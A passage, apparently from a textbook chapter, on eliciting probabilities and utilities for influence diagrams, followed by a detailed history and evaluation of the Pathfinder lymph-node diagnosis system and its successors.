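An event must be clearly defined before anyone can give a probability for it. Howard's clarity test again uses the clairvoyant, who knows every fact, past and future, but exercises no judgment. A quantity passes the test if the clairvoyant could give its value without asking what the analyst means. "The patient has a fever" fails because people draw the line at different temperatures, but "The patient's temperature is above 38°C when the physician first examines him" passes. Without such definitions, two experts may give different probabilities only because they define the event differently.

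Henrion defined temporary damage to a tree as a 25% loss of fruit this year, and permanent damage as a 60% loss this year and a 15% loss in every later year. Most of the quantities were continuous, so he had to divide them into levels. Every extra level enlarges the probability tables, so he gave most quantities two levels and used three or four only for those most likely to affect the decision.

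### Thinking backward

Henrion started at the value node, the total cost to the orchard owner, and worked back to whatever could affect it. For each disorder he asked the pathologist what could cause it, what effects it could have, and what evidence he would look for. They left out anything that seemed unlikely to change the decision about fungicide. The first version of the structure took about a day.

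In *A Backwards View for Assessment*, a paper from the 1980s, Shachter and Heckerman (2013) recommend building diagrams from causes to effects, the opposite direction from rule-based systems. The analyst asks for the probabilities of effects given their causes, which people find easier to judge, and uses Bayes' theorem to calculate the probabilities of causes given effects.

The psychological part of this argument has thin support, since Shachter and Heckerman cite only one study for it, a 1984 paper by Benjamin Kuipers and Jerome Kassirer on causal reasoning in medicine. Their other arguments don't depend on psychology. One is that causal models are often simpler. For example, congestive heart failure and nephrotic syndrome, a kidney disease, arise independently, but both can make the ankles swell. Heart failure can also enlarge the heart, which shows on an X-ray, and nephrotic syndrome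 can make the urine frothy. With arrows from the two disorders to the three findings, the diagram needs 10 probabilities. With the findings first, it needs 22, because once a doctor sees swollen ankles, evidence for one disorder is evidence against the other.

Another argument is that causal numbers stay valid for longer. Suppose D spreads, so that 30% of the physician's patients have it instead of 10%. She changes that one number. D still leads to P in 80% of cases, and P still produces the symptom in 70%. If she had drawn the chain as S → P → D, she would have entered five different numbers, and all of them would now be wrong:

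| Probability of | When 10% have D | When 30% have D |
|---|---|---|
| S | 30.8% | 37.3% |
| P in patients with S | 48.9% | 64.8% |
| P in patients without S | 9.3% | 16.5% |
| D in patients with P | 37.2% | 69.6% |
| D in patients without P | 2.5% | 9.2% |

With the old numbers, treating a patient who has the symptom gains only 0.16 points over not treating. The true gain is now 3.6 points.

Causal probabilities can change too. If the physician moved to a hospital that sees more advanced cases, D would be more common, but it might also lead to P in more than 80% of cases. Sometimes the cause is also easier to observe than its effects. After a car crash, for example, the doctor knows about the crash and is looking for hidden injuries.

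Asking an expert about causes also uncovers missing nodes. Henrion's pathologist first thought that cold winters without snow cover separately caused cold stress in the orchard's trees and reports of cold stress from the wider region. He then decided that these two effects were not independent, even given the weather records, because he had been thinking of a third quantity that nobody observes directly, whether the region had actually suffered cold stress. Once Henrion added a node for it, the pathologist judged the two effects independent given that node.

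### Asking for probabilities

A probability wheel lets an analyst assess a physician's probability without asking her for a number. The wheel is a disc with a colored sector that the analyst can enlarge or shrink. He asks her to choose between winning a prize if a patient with D turns out to have P and winning the same prize if a spinner lands on the colored sector. He adjusts the sector until she doesn't care which bet she gets. If the sector then covers 80% of the disc, her probability that a patient with D has P is 80%. According to Henrion and colleagues, many experts come to prefer giving numbers directly as they gain experience.

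The probability wheel doesn't work for rare events, because a probability of 1 in 1,000 would be a sector about a third of a degree wide. Analysts use odds or their logarithms instead. On a base-10 log-odds scale, probabilities of 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 are about −2, −3 and −4. The expert can then place rare events on a scale where each tenfold difference is one step.

Henrion's pathologist usually began with a phrase such as "a toss-up" or "unlikely", then turned it into one of thirteen numbers between 0 and 1. The analyst can't do this conversion for the expert, because people use the same phrase to mean different probabilities.

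For a continuous quantity, such as a repair bill, the analyst can fix the probability and ask for the value ("What cost does the repair have a 10% chance of exceeding?"), or fix the value and ask for the probability ("How likely is the repair to cost more than $5,000?"). An experiment in *A Comparison of Two Probability Encoding Methods* found a slight but consistent advantage for fixing the value. The answers were somewhat more accurate, and most participants preferred this method.

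### Overconfidence and other biases

Experts tend to give probabilities that are too close to 0 or 1, and ranges that are too narrow. Suppose the physician is slightly overconfident and says that 70% of patients with P have the symptom and 20% of patients without P do, when the true figures are 65% and 25%. She should then treat nobody. Her policy of treating patients with the symptom lowers her expected utility by 0.24, five times what she thought observing the symptom was worth.

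*Modeling challenges with influence diagrams* (Bielza, Gómez and Shenoy, 2010) describes several mental shortcuts that distort people's probability estimates. People overestimate the probability of events that come easily to mind, so a doctor who has just seen a rare disease may think it too likely in the next patient. They also start from an initial figure and adjust it too little. Expertise in the subject does not remove these biases.

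Montibeller and von Winterfeldt (2015), in *Cognitive and Motivational Biases in Decision and Risk Analysis*, separate biases that are easy to correct from those that are not. Forgetting how rare a disease is is easy to correct, because the analyst can ask for the disease's frequency separately and then apply Bayes' theorem. A causal diagram does this automatically. Overconfidence and insufficient adjustment are much harder to correct, and so are all the biases that come from wanting a particular answer, as when a contractor gives a low estimate of a project's cost.

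SRI's analysts developed an interview protocol to reduce these biases. Spetzler and Staël Von Holstein described it in *Probability Encoding in Decision Analysis* (1975). In the protocol's later form, the analyst first explains the purpose of the interview and looks for any motive the expert might have to slant his answers. They then agree on an exact definition of the quantity, and the analyst gets the expert to think about his evidence and about common biases. The analyst asks for probabilities only after this, then checks them by showing the expert the resulting distribution or offering him bets on it.

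The evidence that such measures work is mixed. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt report that early attempts at correcting biases had little effect, and that more recent results are only slightly more encouraging. Against overconfidence, they recommend training experts in probability, asking for the highest and lowest plausible values before the middle one, and having experts imagine how the truth could fall outside their range. They also recommend fixing values and asking for probabilities, instead of the reverse. Experiments have tested this last method, but other parts of the standard advice rest on practitioners' reports.

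The full protocol can take 30 minutes for each number. At that rate, the physician's five probabilities would take two and a half hours, and a network with a thousand would take 500 hours. Analysts have time for it only on the numbers that matter most.

### Asking fewer questions

The easiest way to ask the expert fewer questions is to give each node fewer parents. Bielza and colleagues describe a medical bill that depends on five treatments, each with three options. If the bill has five levels, its table needs 3⁵ × 4 = 972 numbers. If the analyst instead adds up the costs one treatment at a time, with a new node for each running total, no node has more than two parents and only 216 numbers are needed. Because a running total can't go down, many of those entries are impossible, which leaves 126.

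Henrion found a similar shortcut. The pathologist thought that waterlogging and winter cold of equal severity had the same effects on the roots, so Henrion added a node for the more severe of the two and made it the parent of the symptoms. This cut each symptom's table to a third of its size.

The noisy-OR model reduces the number of questions an expert must answer when several causes can each produce the same effect. It assumes that each cause has some probability of producing the effect by itself, independently of whether the others do. The effect is then absent only if every cause that is present fails to produce it, so the analyst can multiply those causes' probabilities of failure to get the probability that the effect is absent.

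No diagram lists every cause. The model therefore includes a leak, p₀, the probability of the effect when none of the listed causes is present. Let pᵢ be the probability of the effect when cause i is the only listed cause present. Then

Pr(effect | causes present) = 1 − (1 − p₀) × Π [ (1 − pᵢ) / (1 − p₀) ]

where the product runs over the causes that are present. The division is there because the expert's pᵢ already includes the chance that an unlisted cause produced the effect. Without it, the formula would count the leak once for every cause.

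In Henrion's diagram, an apple tree that keeps growing late in the season is more vulnerable to cold. A warm fall, late pruning or late fertilizing can cause late growth. The leak is 0.1, and the probabilities for each cause alone are 0.6, 0.8 and 0.8. If a warm fall follows late pruning, the probability of late growth is

1 − 0.9 × (0.4 / 0.9) × (0.2 / 0.9) = 0.91

The same four numbers fill the whole table:

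| Causes present | Probability of late growth |
|---|---|
| None | 0.10 |
| Warm fall | 0.60 |
| Late pruning | 0.80 |
| Late fertilizing | 0.80 |
| Warm fall and late pruning | 0.91 |
| Warm fall and late fertilizing | 0.91 |
| Late pruning and late fertilizing | 0.96 |
| All three | 0.98 |

Henrion had asked the pathologist for all eight numbers, so he could compare the two tables. The pathologist had said 0.9 for a warm fall with late pruning, and Henrion considered the tables almost identical for most purposes. In a harder case, with three disorders that could each reduce a tree's fine root hairs, the model needed five numbers instead of 18, and its largest error was 0.15. With ten yes-or-no causes, it would need 11 numbers instead of 1,024.

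Many medical conditions vary in degree. The noisy-MAX model extends the idea to such conditions by giving the effect the highest level that any of its causes produces. In *Knowledge Engineering for Large Belief Networks*, a paper from 1994, Pradhan, Provan and colleagues (2013) used the model to build a network of 448 nodes for diseases of the liver and bile ducts. They generated the network from an existing program for training medical students and converted the program's frequency ratings into probabilities. They still had to assess more than 560 numbers themselves, most of them leaks.

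Leaks also let an analyst work on one part of a large network at a time, because the leak can account for the causes left out. If growers prune late in 20% of orchards and the analyst removes late pruning from the diagram, the leak for late growth rises from 0.10 to 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.80 = 0.24. Pradhan and colleagues' software made this adjustment automatically.

The noisy-OR model is wrong when causes reinforce or cancel each other. Two drugs that are harmless separately may be dangerous together, but the model would predict little danger from the pair. *Generating Conditional Probabilities for Bayesian Networks*, which grew out of defense applications, argues that causes in that field seldom act independently. It also notes that experts are rarely willing to answer a long list of questions, even if each one is quick. Researchers are still extending this family of models, for instance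 in *Surjective Independence of Causal Influences for Local Bayesian Network Structures* (2025). The builders of Pathfinder, an expert system for lymph-node diseases, reduced the number of questions in another way, by asking which diseases have similar probabilities for a given finding.

### Asking for utilities

Bielza and colleagues consider utilities inherently harder to obtain than probabilities. The usual approach is to break the decision maker's overall aim into smaller ones until each has a measurable attribute. For the bypass patient, the attributes are years of life, quality of life and cost. In a project on treating jaundice in newborns, both doctors and parents helped choose the attributes. An attribute should be included only if leaving it out might change the best choice, and overlapping attributes make the model count the same benefit twice.

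The analyst then assesses a utility function uᵢ for each attribute, from 0 for its worst level to 1 for its best, and combines them. The additive form is a weighted sum:

u = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + … + kₙuₙ, with weights that add up to 1

An additive utility function requires that the decision maker's attitude to risks in one attribute not depend on the others. An analyst can test this by offering a patient two coin tosses. One gives either a long, healthy life or a short, sick one, and the other either a long, sick life or a short, healthy one. The additive form assigns both the same expected utility, so a patient who clearly prefers one of them needs a different form.

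The multiplicative form allows attributes to interact:

1 + ku = (1 + kk₁u₁) × (1 + kk₂u₂) × … × (1 + kkₙuₙ)

The constant k makes u equal 1 when every attribute is at its best. For two attributes, the formula reduces to

u = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + (1 − k₁ − k₂)u₁u₂

If length of life has a weight of 0.4 and quality has a weight of 0.1, a long life of the worst quality scores 0.4 and a very short life of the best quality scores 0.1. A long life of the best quality scores 1, of which 0.5 comes from having both.

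The physician's eight scores show why the analyst has to check the form. If she treats, her scores are additive, with a base of 4 points, 4 more if the patient has D and 2 more if he has P. If she doesn't treat, a patient with neither scores 10. D alone lowers that score by 9 and P alone by 8, but the two together lower it by only 10, to 0. Adding the separate reductions would give a patient with both a score of −7.

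When the worst level of any single attribute ruins the whole outcome, as death does, utilities follow rules much like those of probability. Bielza and colleagues describe how Ali Abbas and Ronald Howard used this to draw "utility diagrams", in which the utility of two attributes is the utility of one times the conditional utility of the other. For example, a cancer patient can say how much she values quality of life at each level of wealth. If she finds it easier to say how much she values wealth at each level of quality of life, the analyst can reverse the arrow.

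Bielza and colleagues list four remaining difficulties in eliciting utilities. Different methods of questioning give very different utilities for the same person, people contradict themselves, they need training before they can answer the questions, and real problems have too many outcomes to ask about. The jaundice problem needed 5,400 utilities, and comparing every pair of outcomes would have taken more than 14 million questions.

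Splitting utility into attributes mainly makes it easier to handle many outcomes. It also introduces a bias, because people don't adjust an attribute's weight enough when its range changes. A patient might give cost the same weight whether the bills differ by $1,000 or by $100,000. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt recommend stating the ranges and asking how much a move from the worst level to the best would be worth on each attribute. They also advise against offering guaranteed outcomes when assessing utilities, because people overvalue certainty.

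Some researchers have tried to avoid asking most of the questions about utilities. Urszula Chajewska and colleagues sorted the utility functions of earlier decision makers into a few groups, so that a new patient had to answer only enough questions to identify his group. Other methods infer utilities from past behavior. Both approaches rely on assumptions that are hard to check, such as that people fall into a few types, or that their past choices reflected what they wanted. Utilities collected in earlier interviews also retain any contradictions in the answers.

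### Testing and revising

Once the numbers were in the apple-tree diagram, the pathologist wrote eight typical orchard cases to test it. In some, the evidence strongly favored one disorder, so the diagram should agree with him. In the others, the evidence was weak or conflicting, so a disagreement could mean either that the diagram lacked something he knew or that he had reasoned badly, as he had about the fungicide.

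Sensitivity analysis helps find which estimates to refine. Henrion showed that errors shrink as they pass from causes to effects. In the physician's chain, the symptom S is 32.5 percentage points more common among patients with D than among those without it, so a 10-point error in the probability of D changes the probability of S by only 3.25 points.

Small errors in an expert's probabilities can grow when reasoning from effects to causes, particularly when the evidence conflicts. In one of Henrion's cases, the weather records made cold stress in the region 95% probable, but nobody had reported any. The pathologist thought there was only a 2.5% chance of no reports if cold stress had occurred, and a 95% chance if it had not. The lack of reports therefore reduced the probability of cold stress to 33%. If he had said 10% instead of 2.5%, the probability of cold stress would have been 67%. An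 expert may not notice much difference between two such small probabilities. A probability of exactly 0 is riskier still, because no later evidence can raise it.

*Decision Analysis for Practitioners*, a 2025 article, describes the aim of this work as a "requisite" model, one sufficient in form and content to resolve the problem. By that standard, the physician can keep her 80% figure as it is, but she should check how often the symptom occurs in patients without P, because a small error in that rate could reverse her decision.

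## Pathfinder, an expert system for lymph-node diagnosis

Pathfinder helps pathologists identify the disease in a lymph node that a surgeon has removed. The pathologist examines thin sections of the node under a microscope, and the patient's other doctors base their treatment on the diagnosis. Researchers at Stanford and the University of Southern California began building Pathfinder in 1983. It eventually had more than 100 variables, compared with about 30 in Henrion's apple-tree diagram, and needed about 75,000 probabilities.

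More than 60 diseases can affect a lymph node. Of these, 25 are benign, 27 are lymphomas (9 of them forms of Hodgkin's disease) and 10 have spread from elsewhere in the body. A pathologist can look for more than 100 features under the microscope. A pathologist who mistakes Hodgkin's disease for mononucleosis leaves a cancer untreated, and one who makes the opposite mistake puts the patient through painful treatment for a cancer he doesn't have.

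Heckerman and colleagues cite a study of almost 9,000 lymphoma cases in which specialists changed general pathologists' diagnoses of certain diseases up to 65% of the time. Disagreement is still common. *Accurate diagnosis of lymphoma on whole-slide histopathology images using deep learning* reports rates of 20% in France and 14.8% to 27.3% in American and British studies. General pathologists can misidentify features or draw the wrong conclusion from them. Pathfinder's developers worked mainly on the second problem.

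### One consultation

Heckerman (1991), in *Probabilistic Similarity Networks*, describes a pathologist's consultation with Pathfinder. The opening screen lists the diseases with their prior probabilities. The pathologist opens a menu of spherical structures and reports that follicles, which are round clusters of immune cells, occupy more than 90% of the section. Pathfinder recalculates the probability of every disease. She then reports that the follicles are packed back to back and show prominent polarity, meaning that each has distinct light and dark zones, and Pathfinder updates the probabilities again.

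She then asks what to look for next. Pathfinder lists four features, with monocytoid cells, a type of white blood cell, at the top. It explains this ranking with a bar chart comparing the two most likely diseases, the early phase of AIDS and florid follicular hyperplasia, a benign overgrowth of follicles. Finding monocytoid cells would usually make hyperplasia much less likely relative to AIDS, and finding none would make it slightly more likely. Looking for them takes negligible effort. She reports that the cells are prominent, which leaves early AIDS as the only disease on the list, though most consultations end with several diseases still possible.

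### Rules, belief functions and probability

The first version of Pathfinder used if-then rules with no measure of uncertainty. It asked questions in a fixed order, and many of them did not help distinguish the diseases still under consideration. This frustrated Bharat Nathwani, the pathologist who supplied most of the system's knowledge.

The team also considered fuzzy decision theory, which is meant for vague terms such as "rare", but found that pathologists disagreed about what the terms meant. One expert called Sternberg-Reed cells, which are typical of Hodgkin's disease, "rare" if there were one to five in four square centimeters of tissue. Another put the upper limit at ten. Four experts therefore agreed on an exact definition for each feature, as the clarity test requires.

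The second version used the Dempster–Shafer theory of belief functions. In this theory, an expert divides a total weight of 1 among sets of diseases to show how strongly a finding supports each set. The team used a simplified form in which the expert could give weight only to single diseases and to the set of all diseases. Nathwani tried the program on real and imaginary cases and was satisfied with it.

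The researchers then realized they could also interpret Nathwani's numbers as probabilities. Without telling him, they switched the program to Ledley and Lusted's simple Bayes model, which assumes a single disease and independent findings, and treated all the diseases as equally common. After running several cases, Nathwani exclaimed that the program had become much more accurate. He had no reason to expect a change, which makes the story more convincing, but it is still one expert's impression of a few cases.

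Heckerman (2013) formally tested the methods in *An Empirical Comparison of Three Inference Methods*, a paper from 1988. Simple Bayes agreed with the expert better than either the Dempster–Shafer method or a method equivalent to combining certainty factors did. Both of those methods rely on the stronger independence assumptions implicit in certainty factors.

In the same experiments, the program made the wrong diagnosis in over 10% of cases because Nathwani had given a probability of 0 to a feature that was unlikely but possible in the correct disease. He had also gone through all the features of one disease before moving on to the next, and later found that he strongly preferred to compare one feature across all the diseases. He reassessed every probability in this way, and the result was Pathfinder III.

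### Comparing two diseases at a time

Pathfinder III still used simple Bayes, although some features clearly depend on each other. In certain diseases, for example, abundant follicles make it much more likely that the channels between them have been destroyed. In 1986 Heckerman and Nathwani tried to draw a Bayesian network that included these dependencies, but failed. When Heckerman asked whether one feature would change the probability of another, Nathwani sometimes replied that he had never thought about the two together. He used each feature to distinguish diseases within a different group, and he never confused the two groups.

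Heckerman invented similarity networks to get around this difficulty. He illustrates them with a patient aged 5 to 18 who has a severe sore throat. The possible causes are viral pharyngitis, strep throat, mononucleosis, tonsillar cellulitis (an infection of the tonsil tissue) and peritonsillar abscess (a pocket of pus beside a tonsil). The expert first draws links between diseases that doctors are likely to confuse, until a path of links connects every disease to every other, which takes only four links here.

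For each link, the expert assumes that the patient has one of the two linked diseases and draws a small Bayesian network containing only the findings that help tell them apart. For cellulitis and abscess, these include the quality of the patient's voice and spots on the palate. All the findings in this network are independent given the disease. For strep throat and viral pharyngitis, the expert also needs arrows between findings. The probability of pus on the tonsils depends on whether the disease affects one tonsil, both or neither. A patient is more likely to look seriously ill if he has a high fever or abdominal pain, whichever disease he has.

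A program then merges the small networks into one that contains every node and arrow found in any of them. To see why this works, suppose that every finding appears in every small network. If two findings are independent given the disease when only strep throat and viral pharyngitis are possible, they are independent given each of those two diseases. The links reach every disease, so findings with no arrow between them in any small network are independent given each of the five diseases.

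The proof is harder when some networks omit some findings, but the conclusion still holds under certain conditions. It settled the questions that Nathwani couldn't answer. If two features never appear in the same comparison, they are independent given the disease.

One of the conditions is that no combination of findings rules out a disease. Pathfinder did not meet it, because many of its probabilities were 0. Nathwani therefore spent more than eight hours checking the merged network by hand, a process he called "quite painful".

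He also disliked having to compare diseases only in pairs, and would have preferred to draw one network for three diseases that all resembled each other. *Inference Algorithms for Similarity Networks* (Geiger and Heckerman, 2013), a paper from the 1990s, allows this and also shows how to calculate probabilities without merging the networks. Suppose that, given the findings, one small network makes disease A three times as likely as B, and another makes B twice as likely as C. The probabilities of A, B and C are then in the ratio 6 : 2 : 1, or 67%, 22% and 11%. This method again requires that no probability be 0, though a slower one works without that condition for some similarity networks.

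### Grouping diseases that share a probability

Similarity networks also reduce the number of probabilities the expert has to supply. A finding that doesn't help distinguish two diseases is equally likely in both. In the sore-throat example, voice quality appears only in the comparison between cellulitis and abscess. The expert gives one probability for each of those diseases, and the program copies the figure for cellulitis to the other three diseases.

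This method misses some equal probabilities. Palatal spots are equally likely in viral pharyngitis, mononucleosis and abscess, but the expert drew no direct link between any two of these. Heckerman therefore added partitions. Before giving any numbers, the expert sorts the diseases for each finding into groups in which that finding is equally likely. For palatal spots, strep throat and cellulitis form a "likely" group and the other three diseases form an "unlikely" group, so the expert needs to assess two probabilities instead of five.

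If a finding has other parents besides the disease, the expert makes a partition for each combination of their values. Take the finding that the patient looks seriously ill. With a mild fever and no abdominal pain, the groups are:

- cellulitis and abscess, which usually affect a small area of the throat
- strep throat and mononucleosis, which tend to affect other organs too
- viral pharyngitis alone

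When a patient has a high fever and no abdominal pain, strep throat and mononucleosis need separate probabilities. The expert can copy the old partition and change only the group containing those two diseases.

Partitioning the diseases into groups lets ordinary probabilities represent evidence that bears on a group without favoring any of its members. Supporters of Dempster–Shafer theory had argued that probability could not represent such evidence.

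Partitions also made Nathwani's probabilities more consistent. The amount of dead tissue in a lymph node depends on how aggressive the disease is. When he assessed each disease separately for Pathfinder III, he gave slightly different probabilities for equally aggressive diseases, so the program treated dead tissue as evidence for one of these diseases over another. For Pathfinder IV, he grouped the diseases by aggressiveness and gave each group one set of probabilities.

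Heckerman recorded how much work the two versions took:

| | Pathfinder III | Pathfinder IV |
|---|---|---|
| Diseases | 60 | 63 |
| Features | 112 | 108 |
| Hours to list diseases and features | 8 | 8 |
| Hours to link similar diseases | – | 3 |
| Hours to draw the small networks | – | 32 |
| Probabilities in the model | 16,620 | 74,854 |
| Probabilities the expert assessed | 16,620 | 13,736 |
| Hours to assess them | 35–40 | 39 |

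Building the structure of Pathfinder IV took about 40 hours. Partitions cut the number of assessments from about 75,000 to 14,000, so Nathwani supplied fewer numbers than he had for the simpler model. A full interview can take 30 minutes per number, which would have meant 7,000 hours for 14,000 numbers, but he averaged about ten seconds each. He was used to giving probabilities by then, and a newcomer would probably have been slower.

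### The cost of a wrong diagnosis

Pathfinder's influence diagram has a decision node for the diagnosis and a value node whose parents are the diagnosis and the true disease. The utility function therefore needs a number for every combination of a disease the patient might have and a diagnosis the pathologist might give, which is roughly 3,600 numbers for about 60 diseases.

The consequences of a misdiagnosis vary widely. A patient with a viral infection who is misdiagnosed with cat-scratch disease takes unnecessary antibiotics for a few weeks. A patient with Hodgkin's disease has a 90% chance of a cure if treatment starts immediately. If the pathologist diagnoses a viral infection instead, that chance will have fallen below 20% by the time the patient returns with major symptoms.

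Money is a poor scale for such a range. Someone might accept $1,000 to run a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, but that doesn't mean he would agree to be killed for $10 million. Howard's model avoids this problem by putting a price only on small risks, typically below 1 in 1,000, where the price is proportional to the risk. Howard called a one-in-a-million chance of death a micromort.

Nathwani's price was $20 per micromort. The team asked what he would pay to avoid risks of death between 1 in 20 and 1 in 1,000, and his answers fitted a constant price to within a factor of two. These risks are at or above the top of the range in which the model predicts a constant price, so the $20 figure is an extrapolation.

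With this price, the team could put minor and major harms on one scale. If he would pay $100 to avoid two weeks of antibiotics, that outcome is as bad as 5 micromorts and has a utility of 1 − 0.000005 = 0.999995. For a major harm, he imagined a pill that would either restore him to health or kill him painlessly. If p is the highest probability of death he would accept to escape the outcome, its utility is 1 − p.

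Nathwani answered as if he were the patient. The team asked him to ignore professional embarrassment, legal liability and the value of a precise diagnosis for research. He grouped diseases with the same treatment and prognosis into 36 classes, which reduced the number of combinations to 1,296. The team avoided more than 80% of the remaining assessments by breaking them into parts, such as the harm of a delayed treatment or of an unnecessary one. Building the utility model still took about 60 hours, longer than building the structure of the network.

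### Recommending tests but not diagnoses

To suggest what to look at next, Pathfinder calculates the net value of each feature f that the pathologist has not yet reported:

net value(f) = Σᵢ Pr(i | φ) × [EU(d′ | φ, i) − EU(d | φ, i)] − cost(f)

Here φ is everything she has reported so far, and i is a possible observation of the feature. The diagnosis d is the best one given φ alone, and d′ is the best one once she has also seen i. The program converts costs in dollars to the same scale as the utilities. It follows the myopic rule, recommending the feature with the highest net value and suggesting that she stop if none is above zero. The developers did not test how much the rule loses in Pathfinder, though the program's questions almost always impressed Nathwani.

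The same utilities could have produced a recommended diagnosis, but the developers did not let the program give one. They found that changing the utilities to suit a different patient could change the best diagnosis. Suppose a patient has a 90% chance of mononucleosis and a 10% chance of Hodgkin's disease, and regards a missed case of Hodgkin's disease as costing 700,000 micromorts. If he thinks unnecessary cancer treatment costs 50,000 micromorts, the expected losses are

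- diagnose mononucleosis: 0.1 × 700,000 = 70,000
- diagnose Hodgkin's disease: 0.9 × 50,000 = 45,000

and he should choose treatment. If he thinks it costs 100,000, the second loss becomes 90,000 and he should decline.

He would want a decisive test in either case, since it would be worth 45,000 micromorts to him with the lower figure and 70,000 with the higher one, before subtracting its cost. The developers found something similar in an informal study. Pathfinder often recommended similar features even when they replaced its utility model with a crude one that scored 1 for correctly classifying a disease as benign or malignant and 0 otherwise. They therefore used one set of utilities to recommend features and left the diagnosis to the doctors. They also hoped that pathologists would begin to report their uncertainty as probabilities, so that treatment could take account of what each patient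 wanted.

### Testing Pathfinder against its expert

Heckerman compared Pathfinder III and IV on cases that other pathologists had referred to Nathwani, which were probably harder than average. He selected more than 100 in sequence but had time for only the first 53. A community pathologist who had recently trained with Nathwani entered what she saw under the microscope into both versions. She could consult their recommendations and a library of over 4,000 images.

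Nathwani then saw her list of features for each case and the two unlabeled sets of probabilities in random order. He rated how well each set matched his own beliefs, from 0 to 10. Pathfinder III averaged 7.99 and Pathfinder IV 8.94, a difference that would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

To find out why the ratings differed, Heckerman examined the 15 cases in which they were more than 1.5 points apart. Pathfinder IV did better in 12 of them. Its dependencies between features helped in eight, but the pathologist had reported features that depend on each other in only three of these. In the other five, the benefit came from how Nathwani had assessed the numbers. For example, he could judge the color of a large cell's cytoplasm (the material around the nucleus) more easily for a specified type of cell than by averaging over all the types in his head.

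Partitions helped in four cases. In another, dividing necrotizing lymphadenitis into two subtypes helped Pathfinder IV. Dead tissue may be absent in the first subtype, but plasma cells are never abundant, while the second may have abundant plasma cells but always has dead tissue. A node with many plasma cells and no dead tissue therefore fits neither subtype, yet a program that combines the subtypes and assumes these features are independent will fail to rule out the disease.

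In two cases, Pathfinder IV did better because Nathwani had learned more since building Pathfinder III, not because of the new methods. On the other hand, the team had tested and refined Pathfinder III on over 300 imaginary cases, compared with about 70 for Pathfinder IV. Pathfinder III did better in three cases, one of them because of an error in maintaining Pathfinder IV's probabilities.

A one-point improvement in ratings doesn't show whether the extra work was worthwhile. Heckerman therefore measured the harm to the patient from acting on the program's probabilities instead of the best available ones. For each case, Nathwani looked at the reported features and gave his own probabilities, which served as the gold standard. Let d_G be the best diagnosis according to these and d_P the best according to Pathfinder. The inferential loss is

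loss = EU(d_G) − EU(d_P)

with both expected utilities calculated from the gold-standard probabilities. If the two diagnoses are the same, the loss is zero.

| | Pathfinder III | Pathfinder IV |
|---|---|---|
| Same best diagnosis as the gold standard | 47 of 53 | 50 of 53 |
| Average loss (micromorts) | 340 | 16 |
| Standard deviation | 1,684 | 104 |

At $20 per micromort, the difference of 324 micromorts is worth about $6,000 per case. Heckerman valued his and Nathwani's time at $400 an hour together, so the roughly 40 extra hours for Pathfinder IV cost $16,000 and would pay for themselves within three cases. If the 60 hours for the utility model are included, the work would take seven cases to pay for itself.

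These dollar figures are much less certain than they look, because all the loss for Pathfinder III came from six cases and all the loss for Pathfinder IV came from three. A difference this large would arise by chance about 8% of the time, so the evidence for a difference in dollar losses is weaker than for a difference in ratings.

Nathwani also supplied the system's probabilities and utilities, rated its output and set the gold standard. The test therefore shows that Pathfinder IV reproduced his judgment better than Pathfinder III did, but it can't show how often he was right. Decision analysts had criticized builders of rule-based systems for using agreement with an expert as their standard.

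Heckerman had considered using the true disease instead. A program that correctly gives Hodgkin's disease a probability of 70% will look bad whenever the patient turns out to have something else, though this evens out over many cases. Identifying the features was a greater problem. Experts tend to recognize the disease first and then report features that confirm it, which makes any program look good. When a nonspecialist entered the features, her mistakes completely hid the difference between the two versions.

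Heckerman and Nathwani (1991), in *An Evaluation of the Diagnostic Accuracy of Pathfinder*, conclude that the program is at least as accurate as its expert. Inferential loss can't establish this when the expert's probabilities are the gold standard, because the program gets a perfect score by agreeing with him, and any disagreement can only worsen that score.

### Intellipath and the later trial

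In 1988 the American Society of Clinical Pathologists began selling a commercial version of Pathfinder called Intellipath. It came with a videodisc of images to help users recognize features. By about 1992, around 200 pathologists were using the program, and the developers had produced similar systems for ten other kinds of tissue, including breast, bone and skin.

Intellipath did worse than a rival program, Professor Amadeus, in one independent comparison. Three pathologists used both programs on 57 lymph-node biopsies. Professor Amadeus used categorical reasoning with defined diagnostic patterns instead of probabilities. Intellipath gave the correct answer in 63% to 72% of cases, depending on the user's experience, and Professor Amadeus in 93% to 96.5%. The evaluators attributed the difference partly to errors in Intellipath's knowledge base, which a sound method of reasoning can't make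 up for, so the result doesn't show that probability was the wrong method.

The Pathfinder team had meanwhile planned a trial with general pathologists, funded by the National Cancer Institute. The grant's record on Grantome, a database of research grants, describes a randomized design and lists a 1997 paper among the results. In that paper, Nathwani (1997), in *Evaluation of an Expert-System on Lymph-Node Pathology*, reports a test of 19 pathologists on 30 slides for which two experts had agreed on a diagnosis. Ten pathologists used Pathfinder for the first 15 slides and worked without it for the rest, and the other nine did the reverse. The percentages of correct diagnoses were:

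| | First 15 slides | Last 15 slides |
|---|---|---|
| With Pathfinder | 35% | 44% |
| Without Pathfinder | 27% | 37% |

Overall, the pathologists were right 40% of the time with Pathfinder and 32% without it, a statistically significant difference. The group that started without the program improved from 27% to 44% when it got access, but this exaggerates the benefit, because the other group improved from 35% to 37% after losing access. The later slides may have been easier, or practice may have helped. Comparing the two groups on the same slides gives a benefit of seven or eight percentage points.

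Even with Pathfinder, the pathologists were wrong more often than right. The program was significantly better than they were at diagnosing from a given set of features, so many of the remaining errors probably came from misreading the slides.

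## Diagrams for medical diagnosis and treatment

Pathfinder suggests what to examine next but leaves the final diagnosis and the treatment to doctors. Many other medical programs are Bayesian networks that only calculate how probable each disease is. *Teaching probabilistic medical reasoning with the Elvira software* (Díez, 2004) uses Bayesian networks for diagnosis and prognosis, and influence diagrams for choosing treatments and evaluating them economically.

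People confuse the two partly because network builders often meant to add decisions later. QMR-DT, a large network for internal medicine from around 1990, stands for "Quick Medical Reference, Decision Theoretic", but the published version contained no decisions or utilities.

### Turning scores into probabilities

QMR-DT began when a group based mainly at Stanford translated the knowledge base of QMR, a diagnostic program, into probabilities to see whether it would work as well in that form. QMR's predecessor, INTERNIST-1, came from the University of Pittsburgh and used scores to rank the diseases a patient might have. In one study INTERNIST-1 did about as well as hospital clinicians on difficult teaching cases, and in another QMR did better than the doctors on the ward. QMR's knowledge base had taken more than 20 person-years to build and by 1989 covered over 600 diseases and 4,000 findings.

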